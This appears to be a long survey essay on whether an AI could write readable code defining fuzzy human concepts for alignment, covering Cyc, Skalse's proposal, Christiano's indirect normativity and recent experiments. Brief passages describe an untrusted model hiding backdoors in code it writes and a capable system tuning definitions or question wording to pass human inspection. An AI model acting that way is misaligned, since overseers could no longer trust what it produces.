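Researchers used a learning algorithm to produce the second part, the rule that gets from this list to "cat", instead of writing it themselves. They gave the algorithm thousands of labelled photographs, and it calculated how much weight each number should have for each category. An engineer can explain why changes in brightness are more informative than brightness itself, but nobody can say which combinations of such numbers correspond to a cat.

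Entrants in the 2012 ImageNet contest trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses about each new picture, and it made an error if none of them was right. A neural network from the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The runner-up had also learned its final classifier from examples, so the gap of almost eleven points shows how much better a system did when it learned the features as well. None of the leading teams entered a completely handwritten rule, so the results don't show how one would have done, although the contest is often described as the defeat of hand-coding. Even the horse program by Forsyth and Fleck had taken its permitted ranges from samples.

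This was the state of the field when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made its comparison between cats and human intentions. It appears in the institute's 2017 agenda and in an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). As with a rule for cats, they considered it "implausible if not impossible" to write out everything an operator intends, even for simple tasks, and proposed that machines learn human values from training data instead. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett agrees that an AI has to learn human values because they are complex, but argues that we can infer little from this complexity about how hard it is to make an AI safe.

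The comparison accurately describes what human programmers could do. But a trained network that recognizes cats is also a program. It consists of a very long series of multiplications and additions, which someone could in principle copy out by hand. People have been unable to compose such a program themselves, or to produce one that they can read. Soares and Fallenstein don't rule out that a machine could do better. Elsewhere in the agenda, they expect that a sufficiently capable automated engineer could contribute to computer vision even if it saw poorly itself, though it might do so by training better networks.

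### Which obstacles would stop any programmer

People cannot observe how they classify. Someone who sees a photograph for 20 milliseconds can say that it showed an animal, but not how they knew. Cyc's staff had a similar difficulty with common sense, which is why they searched texts for gaps instead of listing what they knew. Introspection works better for skills that people learned as explicit procedures, which is not how anyone learns to recognise cats. For example, when Cyc was too slow at a chemistry task, its builders asked chemists how they did it faster, and the answer led to a fast method for balancing equations.

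This obstacle mainly affects programmers who try to define a concept by examining their own minds. A programmer who instead compared millions of human verdicts or studied brains would not need introspection, but would still depend on the evidence people have left behind. People have given no verdicts on some of the cases that matter.

A correct definition has to handle every exception, whoever writes it. People find this difficult because they think of exceptions one at a time, sometimes centuries apart. In 1981 Fodor considered whether "to paint" something means to cover it with paint. If a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders in paint, it hasn't painted them, so the definition needs somebody who does the covering. Michelangelo covered a ceiling with paint, but he was painting a picture on it rather than painting the ceiling, so perhaps the person must intend to cover the surface.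 But a painter who dips a brush in paint intends to cover the bristles and isn't painting the brush, so that definition fails too.

A good generalisation can sometimes replace a huge number of separate rules. Cyc would have needed about 100 million rules to record that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Its builders instead used the biological classification of species and added one rule, which was to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. This works because living things descend from common ancestors in a branching tree. A more capable programmer might find shortcuts that people have missed, but only where the concept has an underlying pattern. Accidents of usage, like the ones in Kovařík's invented history of *cooperation*, may follow no such pattern, in which case the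 definition has to be long.

Rules also interact. Cyc's builders had given it the true rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts. Cyc then inferred that a melted bronze statue is still a statue, because nobody had written a rule that statues must keep their shape. Thirty million rules form about 450 trillion pairs, and a person checking one pair a second would need 14 million years. A fast machine could check all the pairs, but there are 10 million times as many triples, and errors can involve more than three rules.

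Part of this obstacle would remain for any programmer. Lenat and Marcus think a fast, general method of reasoning in a logic as expressive as Cyc's probably doesn't exist. Cyc's general reasoner ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off and relied on more than 1,100 specialised ones. But a definition could instead be a program that takes a case, performs a fixed series of steps and returns a verdict, without searching through the consequences of its rules. The trained networks work this way, and they classify a picture in a fraction of a second. Whoever wrote such a program would still have to find out whether its verdicts were right, and no programmer could try every case.

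Labour is the most clearly human limit. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years of work, and its managers couldn't speed it up by hiring. When they tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer. A system that could copy itself and keep the copies coordinated might escape this limit, and the argument for machine-written definitions rests mainly on that hope. We also can't tell from the human attempts how much labour would be enough. Philosophers mostly worked alone on definitions a sentence or two long, and the one team that wrote millions of rules spent its effort on what follows from being a person and little on how to tell whether something is a person.

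## The argument that a far more capable system could write them

The hope that a superintelligence could define *person* or *dead* rests on three claims, which different writers have defended:

1. Some finite program applies the concept as people do, because a finite brain already does so.
2. Human programmers haven't found that program because they had too little labour, and a superintelligence could supply enough.
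3. People could rely on the finished program without having to trust the system that wrote it.

### A brain as evidence that the program exists

In the comments under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong challenged readers to define *liberty* in code, a task that seemed extraordinarily difficult to Armstrong. One commenter thought it had to be easier than building a human-level AI. Someone who has read Orwell's *1984* and Iain Banks's Culture novels, which are set in a very free society, can tell that people have less liberty in *1984*, and uses only part of their brain to do so. The shortest program that can make this comparison must therefore be shorter than the shortest program that does everything the brain does, which would be a human-level AI. So anyone who can build the AI has already solved the smaller problem.

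This gives a rough ceiling on the length of a definition. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If ten bytes could describe each one, a program simulating the whole brain would take up a million gigabytes, and a test for liberty would need no more than that. The million accidents of usage in the earlier example took up 125 kilobytes, so the range of possible lengths is very wide.

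Another commenter objected that novelists design their worlds so that readers can see through them, and that real societies may be harder to judge. The first commenter offered North Korea and New Zealand instead, but those are also clear cases. A better objection came from a comparison with computer programs. People understand the difference between a program that eventually stops and one that runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell the two apart in every case. Understanding a distinction therefore doesn't guarantee that one's brain can draw it in every case. The brain argument covers one person's actual verdicts, but it doesn't establish that a program exists for the verdicts people would reach after unlimited reflection.

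The commenter also expected people to solve the smaller problem first, or at least at the same time. Armstrong replied that someone could create an AI by copying a brain or simulating evolution, without understanding liberty. Both turned out to be partly right, since language models use the word "liberty" competently even though their makers never had to define it.

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on brains. They use one of Gettier's cases, which illustrates the same point as the stopped clock. Readers can work out that the person in the story doesn't have knowledge, even though no reader has a satisfactory definition of it. Chalmers and Jackson conclude that people who have a concept can usually apply it to a case if they get enough information and reason well. If philosophers define the concept at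 all, they do it afterwards, by collecting verdicts on many cases, looking for regularities and writing more and more complex expressions that fit the verdicts better. A finite expression may never fit perfectly, though Jackson is somewhat more optimistic than Chalmers that one can.

This would help a machine author, which could ask people about described cases as well as use their verdicts on real ones. It would need only people's intuitions about cases, not Jackson's wider claim that philosophy needs conceptual analysis. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and conceptual analysis*, reject that claim but allow that such intuitions may still have a significant role.

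Chalmers and Jackson also consider how much information would settle every ordinary question about things like water and life. Their answer has four parts:

- all the physical facts
- all the facts about conscious experience
- a statement that there is nothing else
- a marker that shows where and when the person asking is located

Chalmers and Jackson list experience separately because they leave open whether the physical facts determine it. If the physical facts don't, a program that receives only physical states isn't guaranteed to identify who is happy, however long the program is. They also exclude psychological, social and evaluative truths from this part of their argument, so it doesn't cover most of what people dispute about *person*.

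### Whether labour was the obstacle

Skalse (2023), in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, suspects that the main problem with hand-written AI is the work it takes, more than its performance. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson took a large team four years, while an afternoon of extra training could probably get similar results from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. This difference in labor would matter less if many language models could spend "1,000 subjective years" on a program over one weekend.

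A thousand years of work without breaks comes to 8.8 million hours. Fitting that into 48 hours would take about 180,000 copies working at human speed, or 18,000 working ten times as fast.

For a rough estimate of the work involved, suppose that someone learns a new concept every minute for 20 years, asleep or awake, and that each concept takes ten lines of code. Twenty years contain about 10.5 million minutes, so the concepts would take about 105 million lines. Cyc's staff spent about 8 minutes on each rule. At that pace, 105 million lines would take 14 million hours, or 7,000 years of human working time. That is three and a half times what Cyc has used, so the fleet would need a second weekend to finish.

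The number of concepts in this calculation is far too high, since a young adult knows roughly 40,000 words, but ten lines per concept is probably far too low. Forsyth and Fleck's horse program was much longer than ten lines and still missed most horses. Dividing the 105 million lines among 40,000 words gives about 2,600 lines per word. Nobody knows whether that is enough to recognise an animal in a photograph, let alone a person in a description of physical states.

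Writing the lines may also be less work than finding out which ones are right. Only people can say how they use a word, and faster programmers don't make them answer questions any faster. If a million volunteers each answered one question a minute for ten hours over a weekend, they would supply only 600 million answers, about six for each line. For the rest, the fleet would depend on what people have already said and written.

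Past experience also counts against hand-written knowledge. In a 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human expertise into their systems, only to be outperformed by general methods that use more computing power. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* gives his example of chess, in which brute-force search on special hardware beat programs built on chess knowledge. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether adding complexity by hand would still be a mistake if there were billions or trillions of AI researchers to do it. Sutton had doubts about the premise, but said the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

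In *Tomas B.'s Shortform*, Tomas B. reasons that methods relying on skilled labour fell behind because computing power grew exponentially while the supply of that labour hardly grew. If AI makes labour abundant, hand-coding might come back. In the replies, one reader thought it would still be more efficient to use the extra labour to improve trained networks. Another pointed out that people never stopped hand-coding in areas such as compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In those areas, engineers can state exactly what the program should do.

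The point about efficiency is convincing for anyone who wants the most capable system, but someone who wants a definition people can read may accept a worse one. Skalse accepts some loss of performance for transparency. How much loss is acceptable depends on the use. A definition of *animal* that is wrong about one photograph in twenty is good enough for sorting holiday pictures, but a powerful system with an equally faulty definition of *dead* in its goal would have an incentive to look for the errors.

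### Trusting the program instead of its author

People can trust a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, because they can check each step. They can't check a chess move this way unless they play well themselves. Skalse compares proofs to what computer scientists call NP problems, whose solutions, such as a completed sudoku, are quick to check even when they are hard to find.

People can usually judge whether to trust a trained network's answer by checking the answer itself, examining the network, or relying on the process that trained it. Skalse proposes another way, in which the network writes a readable program, people inspect the program, and the program produces the answer. People don't need to understand the network, and the program doesn't need to work the way the network does.

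Skalse's example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they can't try every possible question, so they can't be completely sure it never will. If the model instead writes an expert system, a program that applies explicit rules, people might be able to establish that no input makes the program recommend homeopathy. In 2023 Skalse thought GPT-4 could already write a decent medical expert system with a little direction.

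Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, recommends a similar arrangement for running important parts of society. Advanced AI would write deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, and those algorithms would make the decisions. But determinism alone doesn't help people check a program. Most trained networks can also run deterministically, and that doesn't make them any easier to read.

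The comparison with proof is weaker for definitions than for medical advice. A proof checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic, and the theorem is already written down. People can list homeopathic remedies and search the expert system's outputs for them. To check a definition of *dead* in the same way, they would need a written statement of what the program should do in every case, which would itself be a definition of *dead*. They can still check narrower properties, such as whether the program ever counts someone as dead solely for being asleep. But a program could pass every such check and still be wrong about a case that none of them covers.

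One commenter asked how anyone would know that the network writing the program was safe. Skalse answered that in theory the network doesn't have to be safe, if people can verify the program. In practice, the network would have to write code without hiding backdoors that people can't detect. Skalse expects ensuring this to be much easier than making an independent AI safe, because writing a program is a limited task that doesn't require lasting goals. Programmers have held contests for code that looks innocent but does something malicious, so even readable code from an untrusted author needs careful inspection.

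### Whether a readable version is possible

A brain shows at most that some program for applying fuzzy concepts exists, but Skalse's proposal requires one that people can read, and several critics doubt that such a program exists.

One critic, in the discussion that Tomas B. started, challenges readers to write a function that counts the palm trees in a 4K photograph, which the program would receive as about 25 million numbers. The critic argues that anything that turns a giant array of numbers into a set of probabilities will inevitably be a giant array too, whoever writes it. The critic grants that an army of superintelligent programmers might build a chatbot by hand at enormous cost, and that another superintelligence might understand it, but expects the chatbot to be helpless against anyone who put it in situations unlike those its makers had considered.

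A large input doesn't necessarily require a long program. A program that checks whether the left half of a photograph mirrors the right half also has to read 25 million numbers, and a programmer can write it in a line or two. Palm trees are harder to recognize because their appearance varies, as trunks bend and leaves overlap, and because a telephone mast disguised as a palm can look very similar from a distance. The length of the program depends on how many such facts it needs and how far a general rule can replace them, and the critic estimates neither.

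Other participants thought that the complexity might break down into manageable parts. A program that counts palms needs information about trunks and leaves but not about contract law. One of them added that a trained network may use a needlessly messy method, such as adding numbers with a collection of tricks when a better method exists. A large, unreadable network therefore doesn't show that every program for the same task must be like that.

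Some parts might still be hard to explain. A strong chess program may need to reward an odd-looking feature of a position just because players who have it win more often. People can read such a rule if they can recognise the feature, even if they can't say why it helps. The same kind of rule would be alarming in a definition of *person*. If the program lowered its estimate that something is a person because of a seemingly irrelevant feature, a reader couldn't tell whether the rule captured something subtle about how people use the word or an accident of the data.

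Commenters on Skalse's post raised a related worry that readable programs may be fundamentally harder to build than learned ones. They pointed out that all known examples of general intelligence are brains or trained networks, not expert systems. Another commenter expected a collection of special rules to fail on unusual cases, even for a simple task like judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Readable rules would help people understand each failure but wouldn't make failures rarer.

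Skalse concedes that readable programs are probably harder to build, but replies that if they are impossible, strong interpretability must fail too. Interpretability is research into how trained networks work, and its strong form would give people a complete, understandable account of everything a network does. If researchers had such an account of a network that recognises persons, they could write it out as a readable program that recognises persons. So if no such program can exist, no such account can exist either.

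This is a good answer to anyone who rejects readable programs but hopes to understand networks completely. It may even favour writing a new program, since the author can choose the most readable method, while someone interpreting a network has to explain the method it already uses. But the argument need not change the mind of someone who thinks both projects are hopeless, because it gives no reason to think either will succeed. It shows only that a readable program would exist if strong interpretability worked, not that a superintelligence could find it. It also doesn't apply to more modest kinds of interpretability. A tool that detects one dangerous fault in a network could be very useful even if nobody can turn the whole network into readable code.

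### When the author's theory of the world changes

A definition can also break after its author has finished it, because the author turns out to have been wrong about how the world works. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, one example is the concept of mass. Physicists who accepted Newton's theory could have defined an object's mass in at least three ways:

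- what a scale shows when the object is at rest
- its momentum divided by its speed
- the force on it divided by the acceleration that the force produces

At everyday speeds all three give practically the same number. For a car on a motorway they differ by about one part in 100 trillion, which no measurement at the time could have detected. But in special relativity momentum is γmv, where m is the mass at rest, v is the speed and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), with c the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25. An object with a mass of 1 kilogram at rest then has a mass of 1.25 kilograms by the momentum definition, and γ³, or about 1.95 kilograms, by the force definition if the force acts along the direction of travel. So there are at least three candidates to replace the single concept that Newton's followers had. Most physicists now use "mass" to mean the mass at rest, but earlier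 usage didn't require them to choose that meaning.

A superintelligence might revise physics more than Einstein did. If it had defined *person* as a program that takes a list of particles and their positions, and then adopted a theory without particles, it could no longer give the program its input. It would have to translate the definition into the new theory, and several translations might classify everyone alive today the same way but classify a copied mind differently.

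People handle some changes of this kind easily. Chalmers and Jackson imagine finding out that the liquid in our rivers and oceans is made of a molecule, XYZ, instead of H2O. People would conclude that water is XYZ, but a program that had defined water as H2O would report that the oceans contain none. An author could try to include rules for revising the definition, based on how people adapt. But Chalmers and Jackson add that some concepts may no longer apply in any definite way when the world differs too much from what people assumed. In that case no translation is correct, so somebody has to choose one.

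In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer describes the difficulty from the more capable party's side by imagining humans who serve ants. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts", not what humans consider good care. In one version, the humans fail to stop a disease they could have stopped if they had tried to learn more about the world. Humans who did learn about disease would understand the colony's situation in terms the ants don't have, and would then have to decide what the ants' concept of a threat implies about microbes.

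### Delegating the definition

People could give a superintelligence a method for working out a definition instead of asking it for a finished one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he discusses it mainly as a way to give an AI good values. For *dead*, the method might be to count someone as dead if people would do so after learning all the relevant facts and thinking it through.

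In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a formal version, which works roughly like this:

1. Record one person's brain in enough detail to pick out, mathematically, a program that behaves as the brain does.
2. Describe, also mathematically, a simulated environment in which that person has practically unlimited time and computing power to think.
3. Define the AI's goal as whatever the simulated person would eventually write down.

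The simulation would be far too large to run, so the AI would instead reason about its probable result, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number without calculating all its digits. If the simulated person's task were to define *person*, these three steps would amount to a definition, even though nobody would yet know its content. People could inspect every step and still be unable to predict whether a frozen embryo would count as a person under it.

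Delegation avoids part of the change-of-theory problem, because the simulated person could learn the new physics before answering. It doesn't settle whose concept counts, since somebody still has to choose whose brain to record. It also allows new errors. Christiano's proposal inspired Armstrong's *Siren worlds*, which describes the danger of searching through all possible futures. The same danger applies to a simulated person who searches through all possible definitions.

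Armstrong suggests searching less thoroughly. People could accept the first satisfactory future instead of looking for the best, or consider only the roughly 33.5 million futures that 25 yes-or-no decisions could produce. Similarly, they could accept the first definition that passes their tests instead of the highest-scoring one. Crucially, Armstrong requires that none of the options come from a system that is trying to pass the inspection. A superintelligence that writes definitions to get them accepted would violate this condition.

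In the exchange about liberty, a commenter proposed a simpler kind of delegation, in which the AI would consult a simulation of a reasonably intelligent first-year philosophy student and avoid anything the student considered an offence against liberty. Armstrong thought that programmers could probably make the AI follow the student's answers, but that instead of defining *liberty* they would have to define an acceptable way of asking the questions, which would be very hard. People's answers depend on the wording, the order of the questions and what the questioner leaves out, and a capable system could search for the version that gets the answer it needs.

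## Concepts that AI systems have already written as code

Language models have written working programs for robot skills, handwritten digits, spam and news topics. These programs do best with words or columns of numbers as input. With pixels, they usually either do much worse than a trained network or rely on one.

### Early attempts, 2023 and 2024

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. The researchers also wrote a reward function by hand, a program that scores the robot's movements so it can learn by trial and error, but this produced a clumsier flip. Some skills seemed to need human feedback, because people can recognise a good backflip more easily than describe one.

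*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for training simulated robots. GPT-4 received the simulator's code and a short description of the task, and wrote 16 candidates. Simulated robots trained on each one. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a report on how the training had gone, and wrote 16 more. Five runs of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task. On 24 of 29 tasks, the resulting robots did at least as well as robots trained on reward functions written by human experts. The method also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, which no one had managed before.

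People can read these programs and find mistakes in them. Ma and colleagues print one that scores a robot hand on turning an object. It adds 0.5 times a score for the object's orientation and 0.3 times a score for keeping a fingertip close, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. But the penalty shrinks as the speed rises above the limit, when it should grow. It lowers the total score by about 0.12 points at a speed of 0.6, just above the limit, and by only about 0.001 points at a speed of 1.5.

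A reward function can contain such a mistake and still work, because it only has to teach the skill, not define it. People had already written a separate measure of success for each task, and Eureka used that measure to pick the best candidate. Where the measure did not capture what people wanted, Eureka used human feedback. After people typed corrections to how a humanoid robot ran, a large majority of 20 volunteers preferred the new gait, although it was slightly slower.

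Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, started from trained networks instead of a written request. Their method, MIPS, converts a small network into Python. For the addition of two binary numbers, it works like this:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test sum right. The network reads one digit of each number at a time and keeps a few internal values between steps.
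2. Simplify the weights without changing what the network does, and round any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the internal values during many sums. The 10,000 recorded points form four tight clusters, as two yes-or-no values would. One value is the digit to write down and the other is the carry.
4. List how each combination of internal values and incoming digits leads to the next one, and search for the shortest formula that reproduces the list.

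The result is the method children learn at school, which carries a 1 if at least two of the three digits in the column are 1. Step 2 makes the programs much easier to read. For example, the program that adds up the last five numbers simply stores those numbers and adds them. Without step 2, it starts from values such as 198 and −11 and updates them with formulas that nobody would recognise.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30. The tasks all had exact rules, such as keeping a running total or checking whether a number is even, and Michaud and colleagues kept only those that a network could learn perfectly. They call the conversion "defuzzification", but it removes noise around an exact rule. MIPS failed on tasks where the network used continuous quantities, such as tracking which number had appeared most often. A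 network that recognises animals probably relies on many such quantities, and there may be no exact rule underlying them.

Also in 2024, two researchers at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, tried to build a readable recogniser for photographs of flowers, mostly daisies. They wrote a hierarchy of parts, in which petals and a central disc make a flower head. An existing model cut the photographs into pieces, and the researchers sorted the pieces by hand because AI models did it too unreliably. They then trained one tiny network to recognise petals, another to recognise discs, and a third that combined the two to find flower heads.

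The finished recogniser was right 76% of the time on a test where half the photographs showed the flower and guessing would score 50%. An ordinary small network scored 92%. Only the hierarchy was written down, and every part that processed pixels was learned. The researchers also asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extend a larger hierarchy picture by picture. That hierarchy kept growing at a steady rate, with no sign that a general rule was replacing the separate entries.

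### Written measurements for pictures and texts

A program can avoid the hardest part of vision by calling a trained model. *DiSciPLE* (2025) describes a search for readable programs that estimate quantities such as population density from images. A language model proposes the programs, which call a trained recognition model. People can read how a program combines the recognition model's results, but they can't read how that model produces them.

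*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) describes programs that sort pictures without a trained neural network. A language model wrote Python functions that each measure one thing about a picture. The more successful of the paper's two methods grows a decision tree, which sorts pictures through a series of tests. The method finds the branch with the most errors and prompts the language model to write new measurements that might separate the kinds of picture confused there. One branch confused handwritten 5s with 8s, so GPT-5-mini wrote 30 lines of code that count the loose ends of the pen strokes. An 8 has few loose ends because it is made of closed loops.

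A standard algorithm then fitted 500 decision trees to the results of up to 1,000 such functions. The table shows the share of correct answers on two well-known collections of small greyscale images.

| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with functions by GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Trees with functions by GPT-5-mini (2025) | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| Trees with raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.3% |
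| Best neural network | 98.8% | 90.9% |

The newer model closed nearly two thirds of the gap to the best neural network, using only labels such as "digit 0" or "T-shirt" and none of the pictures. But both collections are easy. On the clothing pictures, trees given only the raw pixels did almost as well as trees given the written functions.

The functions were most useful for finding out why a program failed. Poesia and Sampaio trained a program on pictures of land birds and water birds, where the background usually matches the bird. It recognised every land bird in front of land but only 84% of those in front of water. For one misclassified bird, two of the three most influential functions had descriptions that mentioned vegetation. Jérémie and Perrinet's animal network also relied partly on the surroundings, but they had to change the test pictures to discover this.

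The same method learned to distinguish essays, stories and news articles by people from those by chatbots. It scored 98.8 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, compared with 99.0 for a specialised detector that uses neural networks. Two of its three most important functions checked quotation marks. People tended to use either all curly or all straight ones, while the chatbots often mixed them. This is a good clue in that collection, but it has nothing to do with what it means for a person to have written something, and it would disappear if a chatbot used quotation marks consistently.

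### Rules for spam, reviews and news

Rules for text can be much shorter. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which builds a classifier one rule at a time. CLIPPER gives a language model up to 100 labelled examples, and the model writes a rule as a short Python test. CLIPPER runs the test on all the training data, weights it by how often it is right, and then draws new examples, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong. The finished program adds up the weights of the rules that match and runs without the language model.

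Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on detecting spam messages and on labeling reviews as positive or negative. With 750 training examples, it got 16.4% wrong on average, compared with 26.0% for an older algorithm that could use the same kinds of word tests. The language model's training already covers the words people use to praise and complain, whereas the older algorithm has to learn them from the examples. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other ways of learning rules and trees, so their results don't show how much less accurate it is than a neural network.

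In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the names of four news topics and a list of 2,000 common words, but no articles. In the simplest version, Claude assigned each word a weight for each topic, about 8,000 numbers in all, and the program added up the weights of the words in an article. It put 84.5% of articles under the right topic. The same program with weights fitted to 10,000 labelled articles got 86.6%. Anyone can look up any of the weights, such as the weight of "goal" for sport.

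### Writing a network's weights

Claude's word weights are an example of weight-space programming, in which a language model chooses a network's weights instead of setting them by training. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term in November 2026. The result is formally a network but may be closer to code. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests that the language model first works out a rule and then expresses it in weights. In 21 networks written this way for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and nearly all the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

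Photographs are a harder test of this approach. Ok and Lee used a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, six of which are animals, including horses. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks of eight designs, which classified between 21% and 28% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The same designs trained on 45,000 labelled photographs got 49% to 71%. Ok and Lee think the written networks did worse because a weight on a single pixel has no meaning anyone can name.

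Claude then worked from a different input. DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled pictures, sorted each patch of a photograph into one of 256 types. Claude looked at five photographs containing each type of patch, named the objects in them, and filled in a table of how strongly each type indicates each category. This table of 2,570 numbers classified 96.1% of photographs correctly. But fitting a table to only 100 labelled photographs worked about as well, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from DINOv2. People can read the table, but most of the concept is inside DINOv2, just as a one-line program that points to a category inside a model leaves most of the concept in the model.

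Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, tested concepts that textbooks define. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write small networks for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans from medical knowledge alone. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a picture from a class above one from outside it, so guessing gives 50%. Claude's networks averaged 72% and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 71%, while the same network trained on 256 labelled pictures averaged 83%.

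In another task, a correct textbook definition failed. The networks had to tell whether a uterus in a synthetic MRI image bends forward or backward, which doctors define by the angle between the cervical canal and the cavity above it. Astra followed the definition literally and compared the upper part of the picture with the lower part, where it expected the canal. The pictures weren't laid out that way, so its networks ranked only 14% of pairs correctly. Opus used a cruder measure, the overall slant of the edges, and got 76%. Swapping Astra's two answers would have given 86%, but Astra had no labelled pictures that could have revealed the problem. Training on 117 labelled pictures gave 99.6%.

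### What readability costs

Across these studies, the gap in score between readable code and fully trained models depends mostly on the input. It was about two points for news topics, and two points for small grey pictures with GPT-5-mini's functions. For colour photographs, it was more than 20 points in every comparison between the range of scores for written code and the range for fully trained models.

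Stronger coding models have narrowed the gap with trained networks on some tasks, most clearly on the grey pictures. On colour photographs, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 29% with one of Ok and Lee's designs, compared with about 25% for the less capable Opus 5.5, but both were still far below the trained networks. In CLIPPER, the choice of model hardly mattered for predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer would leave or a defendant would reoffend. Six models, including one small enough to run on a home computer, scored within 1.5 points of one another. Better coding models may have little room to improve on these tasks, since a few columns of data don't determine what someone will do.

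None of these experiments came close to the thousand years of labour that Skalse imagined. Ok and Lee report costs for a different task, answering school science questions, where the most expensive series of programs cost $490. For $29, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4,288 short facts, such as that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly, and a fixed procedure for looking them up. This miniature Cyc answered 51% of four-option questions correctly, and 54% after four rounds of revision, which raised the total cost to $144. A small pretrained language model, further trained on such questions, answered 82% correctly. The table of facts scored lower, but people can repair it easily, because removing one line changed only about one answer in 3,530 on average.

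A longer program isn't always more accurate. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes programs that predict how people and other agents will act, and the shorter ones predicted better. CLIPPER's programs for tables typically had 5 to 14 rules, which a person can read in a few minutes. Poesia and Sampaio's method used up to 50,000 lines for a program that evaluates chess positions. Each function is readable, but reading 50,000 lines at ten lines a minute would take 83 hours, and the reader would still have to make sense of the 500 decision trees that combine the results.

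*Agentic-imodels* (2026) measures a program's readability by testing whether a language model can answer questions about it from its printed text alone. A program could do well on that test and still be too long for any person to read.

### How fuzzy these concepts are

The tasks that MIPS solved have no borderline cases, but a few of the other concepts do. An article about the sale of a football club could count as sport or business, and a review can praise the food and complain about the service. But the tests gave each article and review a single correct label, so a program that detected that the football article was borderline would have scored no better than one that guessed.

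In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang turned a vaguer judgement into code, though it was a language model's judgement rather than a person's. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy various houses, given the price, floor area and distance to a school, and had another model write a program that would give the same answers. The program recommends a house if it costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 from the school, although few parents would require a minimum distance from a school. It matched Gemini on 87% of new cases, but a program that always answered no would also score well if Gemini usually answered no.

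Even here, somebody had already done the hard part by measuring the house before the program ran. A program for *dead* could be just as short if its input were a hospital chart. It would check whether a doctor had recorded that the patient met either legal criterion for death, and the doctor would already have decided what counts as irreversible. A program whose input was a description of physical states would need its own rule for what counts as irreversible, and none of the programs that AI systems wrote in these studies attempts anything similar.

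The review classifiers come closest to the concept *happy*, since they check for signs of pleasure and disappointment. But they classify texts, and an unhappy person can write a positive review.

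## Learning the concepts from text and images

Ok and Lee's readable table for colour photographs got nearly all its accuracy from DINOv2, a vision network that nobody had given a rule for *horse*. Language models likewise learn the concept *dead* through training, and they use the word competently without being given a rule for it.

### What text supplies

A language model learns by predicting text. Given "The doctor pronounced him dead, and the family began planning the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word was "funeral", an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that "funeral" would have been slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the weights reflect much of what usually happens after someone dies. Cyc's staff searched texts for knowledge that writers had left unstated and wrote it down rule by rule. A language model picks up much of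 the same knowledge because it improves the model's predictions.

The model represents each word in its context as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar vectors, so "dead" in "dead battery" gets a different vector from "dead" in "dead relative". When someone asks whether a patient is dead, the model calculates its answer from vectors like these, without using a definition.

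Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined how closely such vectors match human concepts. They mainly used LLaMA3-70B, an open model trained only to predict text. They gave it example descriptions paired with the matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which it had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it produced exactly the right word 89% of the time.

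To check whether the model was merely copying, the researchers added a false example that paired the test description with a wrong word or a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

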